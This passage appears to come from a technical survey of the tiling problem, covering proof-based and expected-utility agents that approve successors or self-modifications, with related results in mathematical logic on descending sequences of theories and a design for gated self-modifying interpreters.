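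- If "P implies Q" is assertible and P is assertible, then Q is assertible.
- If P(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, P(n)" is assertible.
- All the other axioms of the system are assertible.

The system can then prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. The argument goes line by line through an arbitrary proof. Each axiom is assertible (the last one on the list by capture), and the rules of logic derive only assertible lines from assertible lines. Programmers would argue in the same way that a theory they trust proves only truths, with "true" in place of "assertible". Löb's theorem doesn't block the argument, because the system has no axiom for inferring P from "P is assertible".

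A version of the liar paradox shows that such an axiom would make the system inconsistent. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is also assertible, so the system refutes L. With the added axiom "whatever is assertible is true", the system can conclude from the falsity of L that L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so the system has proved both L and its negation. Without the axiom, the reasoning stops at the refutation of L, and no contradiction follows. The system must also lack the law that every sentence is either assertible or not, because with this law it could prove that a contradiction is assertible.

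Weaver then changes the criterion for action with what he calls the box rule, under which "P is assertible" licenses any action that P licenses. Whatever is provable is assertible, so the rule covers the assistant's report and the two cases that the simpler rule about provability did not cover. If the machine has proved "P, or P is provable", it can conclude that P is assertible, because each half implies it. If it has proved that each P(n) is provable, it can conclude that "for every n, P(n)" is assertible.

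A cruder rule would let the machine delete the words "it is provable that" wherever they occur. Weaver rejects this rule because it turns truths into falsehoods. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting the references to provability turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

The box rule lets the machine act on a proof it hasn't seen, but doesn't let it conclude that what was proved is true. A proof of P by either the assistant or the machine is enough for the machine to act, but the machine can assert P only if it has proved P itself. The assurance that this is safe comes from outside the machine, from Weaver's theorem about false arithmetical sentences, which assumes that the original arithmetic is sound.

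Consistent axioms would not be enough to make the box rule safe. An agent that reasons in PA plus the false axiom "M halts" is safe in the register puzzle under the 2013 criterion, but not under the box rule. The axiom implies that PA is inconsistent. Weaver's enlarged system contains PA, so it proves that it can prove 0 = 1, and therefore that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every sentence follows from 0 = 1, so every sentence is assertible, and the box rule permits every action. The agent's safety depends more heavily on its axioms than that of a machine that fully trusts its assistant's proofs, even though the agent believes less about those proofs.

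*A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) still leaves out the axiom "if P is assertible, then P". The paper compares this axiom to an axiom system that affirms its own consistency. People find the axiom obvious because they are convinced that a rationally compelling argument can't prove a falsehood, but this reasoning becomes circular once such arguments use the axiom. The paper does allow the rule of deduction "given that P is assertible, infer P" in some settings.

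This rule applies only after somebody has proved that a particular P is assertible, whereas the axiom would cover every P in advance. The difference is small for a machine that handles its assistant's reports one at a time, but it matters a lot for A1, which has to decide, before A0 has proved anything, whether to build it.

### Passing on the permission to act

Weaver recognises that delegating action is harder than accepting a report, because A1 has to endorse every judgement that A0 might make. The easiest solution is to use A0 only as a theorem-proving assistant and forbid it to act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. This restriction has the same gap as a hard-wired goal unless it also covers machines that the agent builds.

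If A0 is to act, one can try to give every agent the same theory and let the agents count down from a number that the theory leaves unspecified. The 2013 paper does this with parametric polymorphism, a technique that goes back to Fallenstein. It uses a theory T with an extra constant κ and, for every formula φ, an axiom along these lines:

if κ > 0 and T proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

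These axioms are true for every ordinary number κ. They are true when κ is 0 because they then require nothing. If they are true when κ is 5, then all of T's theorems are true when κ is 5, which is what the axioms require when κ is 6. The same argument leads from 6 to 7, and so on.

An agent in this construction acts only if T proves that the action is safe for the next κ steps. Suppose A1 spends one step building A0. A0 will act only on proofs of safety for κ steps, from which A1 can infer safety for κ − 1 steps. A1 can directly check the step it spent building A0, which brings the total to κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. So A1 can approve a successor with the same theory, goal and criterion, and the line of successors can continue forever.

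To an outside observer, a proof of safety for κ steps guarantees safety for any number of steps, because κ could be any number. The agents can't draw this conclusion. T can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, so an agent can't rule out that its criterion requires nothing. The method also needs a goal that can be divided into steps, such as keeping the world safe up to each moment, which excludes goals like "the button is eventually pressed".

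Weaver counts down layers of assertibility instead of steps. The first agent must prove that its action makes G assertible κ₁ times over, where "twice over" means that it is assertible that G is assertible. Its offspring must prove this for κ₂ layers, the next agent for κ₃, and so on without end, with each number one less than the one before (κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1). If the offspring acts, its parent can conclude that it is assertible that G is assertible κ₂ times over, which adds one layer and gives the parent the κ₁ layers it needs. All the agents reason in the same system, and since none of the numbers has a definite value, Weaver considers their criteria effectively equivalent.

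The parent must also prove that its offspring will act, unless the builders count a failed search as an acceptable outcome, much as ∅ counts as one in the 2013 model. This requirement rules out an offspring that does nothing, but it does not by itself prevent each agent from handing the task to the next, because activating a third agent is also an action.

No ordinary numbers fit the whole list of equations, because they would have to get smaller forever. Numbers such as 100, 99 and 98 can fit any finite part of the list, so the equations don't lead to a contradiction. Weaver assumes that the earlier results about assertibility carry over to this system. But the proof that false sentences are never assertible relies on axioms that are true of the ordinary numbers. These equations can't all be true of them, so the proof doesn't apply to the new system as it stands. The new criteria also break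 the box rule, because adding a layer of assertibility takes an agent over the number of layers it is allowed. Weaver suggests repairing this with infinite numbers of layers but doesn't pursue the idea.

Weaver calls the construction "admittedly nonstandard" and thinks the problem of delegated action, as posed in 2013, is unlikely to have a standard solution. The consistency sequence from the same December workshop is a partial exception, since it uses sound theories to solve the problem for Π1 goals.

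## What logicians have since proved about descending sequences, to 2025

Logicians had studied infinite descending sequences long before MIRI's workshops. Haim Gaifman once asked whether a program could list a sequence of consistent theories in which each proves that the next is consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay answered the question independently, and a 1985 book by Smoryński records the result. Łełyk and Walsh state it in two halves:

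- There is a computable sequence S₀, S₁, S₂, ... of sound theories containing PA such that each Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.
- There is no computable sequence of consistent theories containing PA for which PA proves the single statement "for every n, Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent".

A sequence is computable here (logicians say "recursively enumerable") if one program can list the axioms of Sₙ for any given n. The consistency sequence of December 2013 is an example of the kind of sequence that exists according to the positive half. The negative half rules out the plain descending sequence, because PA could prove in one statement that each theory in the sequence proves the next consistent.

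Albert Visser anticipated Herreshoff's guarded sequence in 1988, when he constructed a computable sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves the full soundness schema of the next. Łełyk and Walsh prove Visser's result with the same kind of guard about contradictions in ZF, and these theories, like Herreshoff's, are unsound.

These papers are about theories, not agents that build successors, so the consequences for A1 and A0 below are inferences from the theorems. For example, the negative half implies that PA can't prove that every agent in such a line can approve its successor, even when this is true.

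### How far trust can go beyond consistency

A parent that knows only that its offspring's theory is consistent can rely on the offspring's Π1 theorems. We need statements with more quantifiers to ask how much more the parent could rely on. A Π2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that P(x, y)", where a computation can check P. Goodstein's theorem is Π2, and so is "whenever the alarm goes off, someone eventually switches it off". A Σ2 statement has the form "there is an x such that for every y, P(x, y)", for example "from some day on, the alarm never goes off again". A Π3 statement is a Σ2 statement with another "for every" in front.

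A theory is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πn sentence. For n = 0 this is ordinary consistency. PA plus the false axiom "M halts" is consistent but not 1-consistent, because it contradicts the true Π1 sentence "M never halts".

A theory is 2-consistent exactly when all its Σ2 theorems are true, because proving a false Σ2 sentence amounts to contradicting its negation, which is a true Π2 sentence. All the Π3 theorems of a 2-consistent theory are true as well, because a false one would have a false Σ2 instance that the theory also proves. Similarly, the Σ1 and Π2 theorems of a 1-consistent theory are all true.

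Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved that there is no computable sequence in which S₀ is 2-consistent and every Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent. The theories only have to contain a weak fragment of PA. To keep the proof short, suppose they contain all of PA, and let D be the sentence "there is a computable sequence of this kind". Now reason in PA plus D:

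1. Take such a sequence and drop S₀. Let E be the sentence "for every n ≥ 1, Sₙ contains PA and proves that Sₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent". E is true, and it is Π2, because it says that certain proofs exist for every n.
2. S₀ is 2-consistent, so S₀ plus E is consistent.
3. S₀ also proves that S₁ is 2-consistent. So S₀ plus E proves that the shortened sequence S₁, S₂, S₃, ... is of the required kind, and therefore proves D.
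4. Since S₀ contains PA, it follows that PA plus D is consistent.

PA plus D thus proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it is inconsistent, so PA refutes D. Since PA is sound, there is no such sequence.

Step 3 of this argument does not apply to the consistency sequence of December 2013. The theories in that sequence are sound and therefore 2-consistent, but each proves only that the next is consistent. The proof also shows why the older theorem requires that PA prove the general statement. When PA proves it, S₀ proves the counterpart of E, so step 2 requires only that S₀ be consistent.

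The 2013 argument about agents and a button leads to the same limit. It needs trust only for the sentence later(n), which is Σ2 because it states that, for some later agent, no proof of a certain kind exists. The argument therefore already shows that if each theory in a computable sequence proves the next 2-consistent, none of them is 2-consistent.

### One level more than the consistency sequence

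Pakhomov and Walsh, however, construct a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent. The proof above doesn't exclude this, because E is Π2 and a 1-consistent theory may contradict a true Π2 sentence.

The construction counts down from a nonstandard number, much as parametric polymorphism counts down from an unspecified κ. Let p be the code of a proof of a false Σ1 sentence in IΣ₂, a fragment of PA. No such proof exists, but assuming that one exists doesn't let us prove any false Π2 sentence. Sₙ asserts that there is such a p, and that a weak arithmetic remains 1-consistent after p − n rounds of adding the axiom that the theory so far is 1-consistent. Sₙ can prove that p is greater than n, because a calculation rules out each ordinary number as a code. So there is always another round to remove, and the offspring's theory uses one round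 fewer. These theories are unsound, because p does not exist.

A construction by Łełyk and Walsh avoids this defect. Roughly, in the version over PA, Sₙ is PA plus the axiom "Sₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent" if a guard holds at n, and just PA otherwise. The guard holds at n if every Σ1 sentence that has a proof in a certain strong reference theory, coded by a number up to n, is true. If the reference theory is 1-consistent, the guard always holds, and a finite calculation confirms it for any given n. The calculation may take enormously long, since it has to run every program that these proofs show will halt.

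Łełyk and Walsh prove that the theories in this sequence are 1-consistent. Their soundness then follows as it did for the consistency sequence.

This gives agents more than the consistency sequence does. If A1 reasons in S₀ and A0 in S₁, A1 can rely on all of A0's Π2 theorems. The agents can then have a goal with no deadline, such as "whenever the alarm goes off, someone eventually switches it off" or "the button is eventually pressed". Every theory is sound and computable, and the line of approvals can continue forever.

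The theorem on 2-consistency applies to a goal such as "from some day on, the alarm never goes off again", which is Σ2. If each agent is a program that writes its successor's code without outside help, the first agent's code determines all the later theories, so the sequence is computable. The theories in such a sequence cannot all be 2-consistent and each prove the next one 2-consistent. This rules out trusting all of a successor's Σ2 theorems, but it doesn't rule out trusting only the sentences an agent needs for one particular Σ2 goal.

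### Trust that rules out every infinite sequence

The theories that mathematicians use in practice, such as PA and ZF, seem to form a single scale of strength with no infinite descending sequence. Sy Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann reported that this has been called "one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics". The pattern does not hold for theories in general if a theory counts as stronger than any theory it proves consistent, because artificial examples such as the consistency sequence then descend forever.

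Walsh's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis* (2020), which includes the joint work with Pakhomov, studies a stricter comparison under which the pattern holds more widely. The thesis uses ACA₀, a theory that covers both natural numbers and sets of them, and that proves the same sentences of pure arithmetic as PA. A Π¹₁ sentence states that every set X of natural numbers has some property that can be expressed by quantifying only over numbers. An example is "This ordering has no infinite descent." A theory is Π¹₁-sound if all its Π¹₁ theorems are true.

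The thesis proves that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories containing ACA₀ in which each theory proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound. This holds even for sequences that no program can list, because a set of numbers can code any infinite sequence of theories. So "there is a set that codes a suitable sequence beginning with S₁" is a single sentence, and a Π¹₁-sound theory is consistent with every true sentence of this form. This sentence replaces E in the earlier proof, and the remaining steps are the same.

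The individual theories still have axioms that a program can list. *A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering* (2022) gives a version that also covers some theories whose axioms no program can list, provided they contain a base theory stronger than ACA₀.

Since Π¹₁-sound theories containing ACA₀ form no infinite descending sequence under this comparison, each has a rank. A theory's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of the theories that it proves Π¹₁-sound. Adding Π¹₁-soundness to ACA₀ α times gives a theory of rank α, whose proof-theoretic ordinal is ε_α. For Π¹₁-sound theories that contain a somewhat stronger base, ACA₀⁺, the rank and the proof-theoretic ordinal are equal. Walsh takes this as support for the common view that the proof-theoretic ordinal measures a theory's strength.

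In the consistency sequence, the proof-theoretic ordinal stays at ε₀ while the theories get weaker. If each agent instead trusts its successor's Π¹₁ theorems, the rank must fall in every generation. An agent whose theory has rank 7 can start a line of at most seven successors. Every line is finite whatever the starting rank, as in the tower. An agent might need this kind of trust for the goal "for every infinite sequence of numbers that the display could show, the alarm is eventually switched off".

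### Sequences that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked whether the theorem on 2-consistency still holds if computing the sequence requires an oracle, a device that solves problems no program can solve. In one version of the question, the oracle determines whether any given program halts. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, describes this version using a program that may revise its answer about the nth theory finitely many times. The program eventually settles on the right theory, but nobody can tell from its output when it has done so.

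The December 2025 paper by Łełyk and Walsh shows that the answer depends on how a formula presents the sequence. A theory containing PA can work out the nth entry of a computable sequence by calculation, so the presentation hardly matters there. With an oracle, Sₙ may have no way to identify the next theory. The paper distinguishes three cases:

- The formula defines the axioms of each theory, and Sₙ proves that the axioms which fit the definition for n + 1 form a 2-consistent theory.
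- The formula picks out a program that lists the axioms, and Sₙ proves that whichever program fits the definition for n + 1 lists a 2-consistent theory.
- The formula again picks out a program, but Sₙ proves the 2-consistency of the particular program that comes next, without having to prove that it comes next.

The results for theories containing PA are as follows.

| What the formula defines | Definitions for which a sequence exists | Definitions for which none exists |
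|---|---|---|
| Axioms | Π1 | Σ1 |
| Whichever program comes next | Π2 | Σ2 |
| A particular program | | Σ2, if each theory proves that there is a next program |

An oracle for halting is enough when the formula defines axioms, because it can decide any Π1 definition. When the formula picks out whichever program comes next, a stronger oracle is needed, because a Σ2 formula can define any sequence that the halting oracle computes. An oracle that also answers halting questions about programs that use the first oracle is enough. Łełyk and Walsh prove corresponding results for n-consistency with n greater than 2. They leave open the case of a particular program when the theories can't prove that there is a next program.

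The simplest version of their construction for axioms seems at first to contradict the theorem about computable sequences. It is the sound sequence described above with "2-consistent" in place of "1-consistent" and with a guard about Σ2 sentences. The guard always holds, so the axioms of Sₙ are those of PA plus the one sentence "Sₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent", and a program can easily list them.

But "Sₙ₊₁" in that sentence stands for the definition, including its guard. Sₙ proves that any theory that fits the definition is 2-consistent. To apply this result to the actual list of axioms, Sₙ would also have to prove that the guard holds, and a finite calculation cannot in general confirm a true Σ2 sentence. By Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem, there are infinitely many n for which Sₙ cannot apply the result to the actual list.

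An agent that can compute its successor's theory may therefore still be unable to approve the successor. A1 can write a verifier for A0 that uses exactly the right axioms, and it can prove that the theory with a certain description is 2-consistent. But it can't prove that the theory in A0's verifier is the one described, so step 2 of the 2013 argument, where A1 assumes that T0 is right, fails. The case of a particular program is closer to what a builder needs, since A1 has A0's program. But if the agents write the programs themselves, the sequence is computable, and the 2018 theorem excludes it.

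### Theories that state one another's truth

Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, studies families of theories that refer to themselves and one another. Their language is that of arithmetic plus a symbol for each theory Sᵢ, so "Sᵢ proves φ" is a basic expression rather than a statement about code numbers. A theory states the truth of Sᵢ if it contains every sentence of the form "if Sᵢ proves φ, then φ". It states the code of Sᵢ if it contains every sentence of the form "Sᵢ proves φ exactly when program e lists φ", for the right number e.

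Given some mild further axioms, a true theory can't include statements of both its own truth and its own code. If it includes its code, the new symbol means the same as the box in Löb's theorem, so a statement of the theory's own truth amounts to its own soundness schema. However, Timothy Carlson proved that a true theory can include a statement of its own truth and a statement that it has some code, without specifying which. Alexander had shown earlier that a true theory can include a statement of its exact code if it doesn't include one of its own truth.

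Alexander extends both results to infinite families of theories, arranged in an order that has no infinite descent and that a program can list. In one family of true theories, each theory states the code of every theory in the family, including its own, and states that all theories below it are true. In another, each theory states that it and the theories below it are true. It also states the codes of those below it, but states only that its own code exists.

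Agents that reason in the first family are like agents in the tower. They know one another's programs exactly, but each can trust only those below it, so every line of approvals ends. An agent in the second family trusts itself without knowing its own code, which falls short of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement that an agent trust its own code. The agent could write an exact copy of its program, but it couldn't prove that the copy reasons in the theory it trusts. Reading its own source code and adding what it finds as an axiom wouldn't help, because the addition would change the theory's code, making the axiom false of the enlarged theory.

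Alexander also considers orders that contain an infinite descent. If the language has a symbol for computable ordinals, and the theories include some elementary facts about them, neither kind of family exists for such an order. Without that symbol, both kinds exist for some of these orders, so there are infinite descending sequences of true theories, each of which states that the next is true and gives its code. Alexander's proof doesn't produce an example. It shows that if no such order existed, one could define which orders have no infinite descent using only arithmetic and a notion of arithmetical truth, which are too weak for that.

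This is compatible with the theorem on 2-consistency only if no program can list one of these descending sequences. A1 could list the theories below its own and pick one for A0, but some may have only finitely many generations below them, and no program can keep avoiding those forever.

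## Tiling without proof: expected-utility agents in work of 2014 to 2025

Every agent described so far has acted on proofs, so what A1's theory can prove about A0's theory limits what A1 can approve. An agent that only needs to expect its successor to do well might escape this limit, and Armstrong gave a reason to think so in April 2013.

### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Armstrong considered a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. He replaced "φ is provable" in Löb's theorem with "φ has probability at least 0.9". The theorem would then be that if the system proves "if φ has probability at least 0.9, then φ", it also proves φ.

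This is false when φ is 0 = 1. The system proves 0 ≠ 1, so it proves that it gives 0 ≠ 1 a probability above 0.9. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that 0 = 1 has a probability below 0.1. It can then prove the conditional "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1" without proving 0 = 1, because the first half is false. A consistent theory can't prove the corresponding conditional "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because it would have to prove that 0 = 1 has no proof.

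Löb's own argument fails here because it needs the rule that whatever is provable is provably provable, and the matching rule for probabilities holds only approximately. A system of this kind has only approximate information about its own probabilities. If it gives φ a probability of at least 0.9, it can be sure that this probability is at least 0.899, or 0.8999, but not that it is at least 0.9.

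Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong did not turn this observation into a tiling result. The observation removes one reason why A1 might be unable to trust A0, but A1 still needs grounds for expecting A0 to do well. A machine must also be able to compute the probabilities, and the known construction showed only that suitable probabilities exist. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky had already said that the Löbian obstacle should not be called resolved without a computable version of the theory and a worked-out example of a self-modifying agent using it.

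### The 2014 note on staged maximizers

In June 2014 MIRI announced a technical report by Yudkowsky, *Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers*, based on work from a workshop the month before. Its agents make a series of choices and replace themselves with successors at every step. Yudkowsky wanted to know what an expected-utility maximizer must believe to choose another such maximizer as its replacement.

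The workshop analysed one candidate condition and ran into the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated. Suppose the successor A0 will choose between a familiar action worth exactly 0.55 and an unfamiliar one worth 0.5. A0 knows the value of the familiar action, but its estimate for the unfamiliar one is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. A maximizer that trusts its estimates picks the unfamiliar action half the time and gets 0.525 on average. A successor that always took the familiar action would get 0.55. If A1 knows how unreliable A0's estimates are, it would rather build that successor than another maximizer.

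In this example, A1 knows something about A0's estimates that A0 ignores. A condition for tiling would have to rule out such mismatches, but the workshop's candidate condition didn't. According to the abstract, maximizing at each stage was not optimal under that condition. Yudkowsky then constructed an "extremely artificial" function η that, according to the abstract, "should" allow maximizers to tile. The abstract leaves the exact necessary and sufficient condition open.

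### Trust as having no wish to interfere

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, returned to expected-utility agents in March 2025. They call their theorems mathematical sketches. They treat an agent as a collection of agent-moments, each making one decision, and ask whether earlier moments trust later ones, in the sense of not wanting to modify them. The answer always depends on which modifications are possible. In this section, A1 is the agent at its present decision, and A0 is the same agent at a later one.

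A policy assigns an action to every observation. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond in a certain way to some other observation. Each self-modifying action has a fake version that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might only pretend to change its own circuits with a soldering iron. The effective policy, as the paper calls it, is the original policy with every self-modification replaced by its fake version and the forced responses written in directly. It produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

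All the theorems assume a fair environment, meaning one that rewards agents for what they do and not for how they think. An environment that punished programs written in C++ rather than Python would be unfair. Without some such assumption, no tiling theorem could hold, because the environment could punish agents that leave themselves unchanged.

The agents follow updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A problem called counterfactual mugging shows why the paper doesn't use ordinary maximizers. Omega, who predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, Omega pays 100 dollars if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth

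½ · 100 − ½ · 10 = 45 dollars.

An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses to pay, since paying is now a pure loss. Before the flip, it would therefore want to rewire itself to pay, so it doesn't tile. A UDT agent evaluates its actions with the beliefs it had before any observation, so it pays without rewiring itself.

In Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, an agent that receives an observation picks the action with the highest expected utility as a response to that observation. UDT 1.1 instead chooses the whole policy at once.

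### Leaving the second press to a later self

The difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 matters in a game from the paper. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and is told it is now on its second try. It earns 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and picks green twice. UDT 1.0 has to guess what it will do on the other try.

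Suppose that A1, at the first press, can also rewire itself so that A0 is certain to press green. The table gives the value in dollars of three options under three beliefs A1 might hold about A0's press if A1 leaves A0 alone. Each belief is the same whichever button A1 presses.

| Probability that A0 presses green | Press red, leave A0 alone | Press green, leave A0 alone | Press green, rewire A0 |
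|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If A1 assigns a probability of 0.2 to A0 pressing green, it would press red if it couldn't rewire A0, but it strictly prefers rewiring. At 0.8, A1 presses green whether or not it can rewire A0, but it still prefers rewiring because that removes a one-in-five risk of earning nothing. A1 has no reason to interfere only when it is certain that A0 will press green. Even then, it is indifferent between the last two options and may rewire A0 anyway. The theorems in *Understanding Trust* establish only that an agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself.

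### The theorems

If two policies with the same effective policy always have the same expected utility, then a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). This is because any self-modifying policy has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which does not involve self-modification.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every response in advance, so there is no later decision for A1 to trust. Fallenstein and Soares made the same complaint about maximizers. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses its responses one by one.

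Theorem 2 gives the same result for single actions under UDT 1.0, but adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent must also judge each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Its effective policy is just as good as its actual one, so by the assumption the effective policy's action is at least as good as the self-modifying one. But the effective policy's action isn't self-modifying, which contradicts the strict preference.

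The Policy Coordination assumption fails in the first row of the table, where pressing green twice is the better policy but the agent values pressing green at 2 dollars and pressing red at 4. The theorem's assumption excludes such cases without argument, and the paper calls it "bold and unjustifiable". The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of its own decisions.

Theorem 3 tries to get the same conclusion from what A1 knows about A0's way of deciding. Let V(a) be the value A1 places on doing a now, and V(a, b) the value it places on doing a now and b later. The theorem has five assumptions:

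- A self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to a different observation, and the new response is not itself self-modifying.
- If a self-modifying action m forces the response b, and m′ is the fake version of m, then V(m) = V(m′, b).
- A1 is certain that A0 will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know which action this will be.
- A1 is certain that the action A0 chooses by this rule is also A0's half of the best pair of actions. The paper calls this Action Coordination.
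- A1 can find a present action a such that V(a, "whatever belongs to the best pair") is at least the value of the best pair itself. The paper calls this Faith in Joint Argmax, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value.

In the last two assumptions, the best pair is the best one whose present action is not self-modifying. The proof compares m with leaving A0 alone:

1. V(m) equals V(m′, b), by the second assumption.
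2. V(m′, b) is at most the value of the best pair, since m′ and b are one of the pairs available.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, there is an ordinary action a for which V(a, "whatever belongs to the best pair") is at least this high.
4. By Action Coordination, "whatever belongs to the best pair" can be replaced with "whatever A0's rule selects".
5. A1 is already certain that A0 will do what its rule selects, so adding this as a condition changes nothing. The value is simply V(a).

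So V(a) is at least V(m). A0's action appears in the argument only under a description, as the Vingean principle requires.

The table shows what two of the assumptions exclude. In the first row, Action Coordination fails if A1 expects A0 to press red, because green belongs to the best pair. A1 might expect red because A0, judging its own press in isolation, will probably find red better. In the second row, if A1 is certain that A0 will press the button in the best pair but isn't certain which button that is, it values leaving the choice to A0 at 8 dollars. The best pair is worth 10 dollars, so Faith in Joint Argmax fails.

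An appendix contains an earlier variant, Theorem 4, with the slightly stronger conclusion that a self-modifying action is no better than its own fake version. But the theorem requires A1 to be certain that A0's best action doesn't depend on what A1 does. This excludes the button game whatever the agent believes, since the best second press depends on the first. Theorem 3 allows the game if A1 is certain that A0 will press green.

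### What A1 has to believe about A0

In the proof-based designs, A1 trusts A0's theory to prove only truths. Here A1 compares two expected values, both calculated from its own beliefs, and trusts A0 unless interfering looks better. No theory gets weaker from one decision to the next, because A1 and A0 use the same prior beliefs and the same rule. But the theorems don't require those beliefs to be accurate, so an agent that badly misjudges its world can satisfy every assumption and still let a later self make a disastrous choice.

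The argument depends mainly on the assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax. A1 can reasonably expect A0 to choose well, but the assumption also requires A1 to put at least the right value on a choice it can't predict. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

The limits on self-modification are also severe, as Demski and colleagues concede. Theorem 3 assumes that a self-modification always works as intended and changes a single response, so it does not cover an agent that replaces its whole program or builds a faster machine. They expect that much of this restriction can be removed, but think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent that changes infinitely many of its responses never sees all the consequences.

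The proof also requires the agent to have beliefs about its own expectations, including what it expects itself to expect. Christiano's probabilistic reflection is one consistent way to do this, but it is impractical to compute. The paper favors starting from logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before there has been time to prove or refute them.

This creates a difficulty for UDT in particular. A UDT agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary because it has done little computation. The agent should benefit from its later thinking without losing the advantages of being updateless. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice flips. If, on tails, Omega asks what the agent would have done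 after these same practice flips, UDT 1.1 learns from them and pays whenever the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores them and always pays. It learns from evidence exactly when learning is advantageous, and Demski and colleagues want an agent that treats the results of its own calculations in the same way. They conjecture that certain extra coherence rules would be enough for a tiling theorem, but have not proved it.

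### Later work

Demski followed the paper with *Communication & Trust* in 2025. According to Demski's January 2026 note, *understanding trust project update*, *Communication & Trust* drops the separate class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain. Instead, the agent believes that any action has some chance of disrupting its own computation. This is closer to the 2014 suggester-verifier design, where A1 had to allow for a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment. Demski calls the change an incremental improvement.

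The forum post *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* treats self-modification as a change of code rather than of single responses. The utility depends on an endless sequence of future actions, but the agent refers to them only through its starting code and the code it might switch to, so it can reason about the whole sequence without writing it out.

An unsigned and unrefereed manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes Faith in Joint Argmax, the assumption that Demski and colleagues found too strong, by allowing A1 to undervalue A0's choice by up to some amount ε. The proof of Theorem 3 uses the assumption only once, and the steps after it are exact, so the error stays the same size. A self-modification can then look better than leaving A0 alone by at most ε. In the second row of the table, ε is 2 dollars, which is exactly the advantage of rewiring.

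The manuscript then argues that ε shrinks to zero on average if the agent repeatedly faces the same decisions and learns from the results. In one version, the agent must keep trying every combination of actions, but ever more rarely. It can do this without modifying itself, by trying the fake version of a self-modification together with the response that the real one would have forced. This argument requires many conditions on learning and the stability of the environment, and it doesn't apply to an agent that decides only once. It also still covers only self-modifications that change a single response. If the successor reasons with a separate set of beliefs, as a newly built machine might, the central comparison between modifying and not modifying has to be worked out again, which the manuscript leaves as an open question.

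## Untrusted proposers and proof checkers in working systems, 2025 to 2026

The 2014 agent can use an untrusted suggester because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Developers of proof software have relied on the same fact since the 1970s, when Robin Milner designed a system called LCF. Any program could try to construct a proof in LCF, but only a small trusted core could certify the result as a theorem. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin 2026), an invited paper at the logic conference LICS, applies this separation of proof search from trusted checking to programs that modify themselves. It cites LCF and older work on self-modifying programming languages, but none of the tiling papers.

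### Programs that change their own interpreter

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. In a reflective tower, a second interpreter runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on, and a program can alter the interpreter running it. Researchers have built languages that work this way since the 1980s, but they are hard to reason about because a change to the interpreter can change what every program does. Amin cites a proof by Mitchell Wand that, in one setting of this kind, two programs are interchangeable only if they are identical except for the names of their variables.

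Amin proposes a design with three parts:

- The substrate is the system that changes, such as an interpreter.
- The gate is a checker, ideally small and mechanical, that admits or rejects each change.
- The proposer is a person, a language model or a search procedure that submits a change along with whatever evidence the gate requires.

In Amin's main example, the evidence is a proof in Lean, a proof assistant with a small kernel that checks every proof. The proposed change concerns how the interpreter applies a function to its arguments. The expression (2 3 4) normally fails because it has a number where the function should be. The change makes a number in that position mean multiplication, so (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate admits a change only with a proof that every call that worked before still gives the same result. The multiplication change has such a proof, and (+ 1 2), for example, still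 gives 3. A change that doubled every numerical result would make (+ 1 2) give 6, so it has no such proof, and the gate rejects it.

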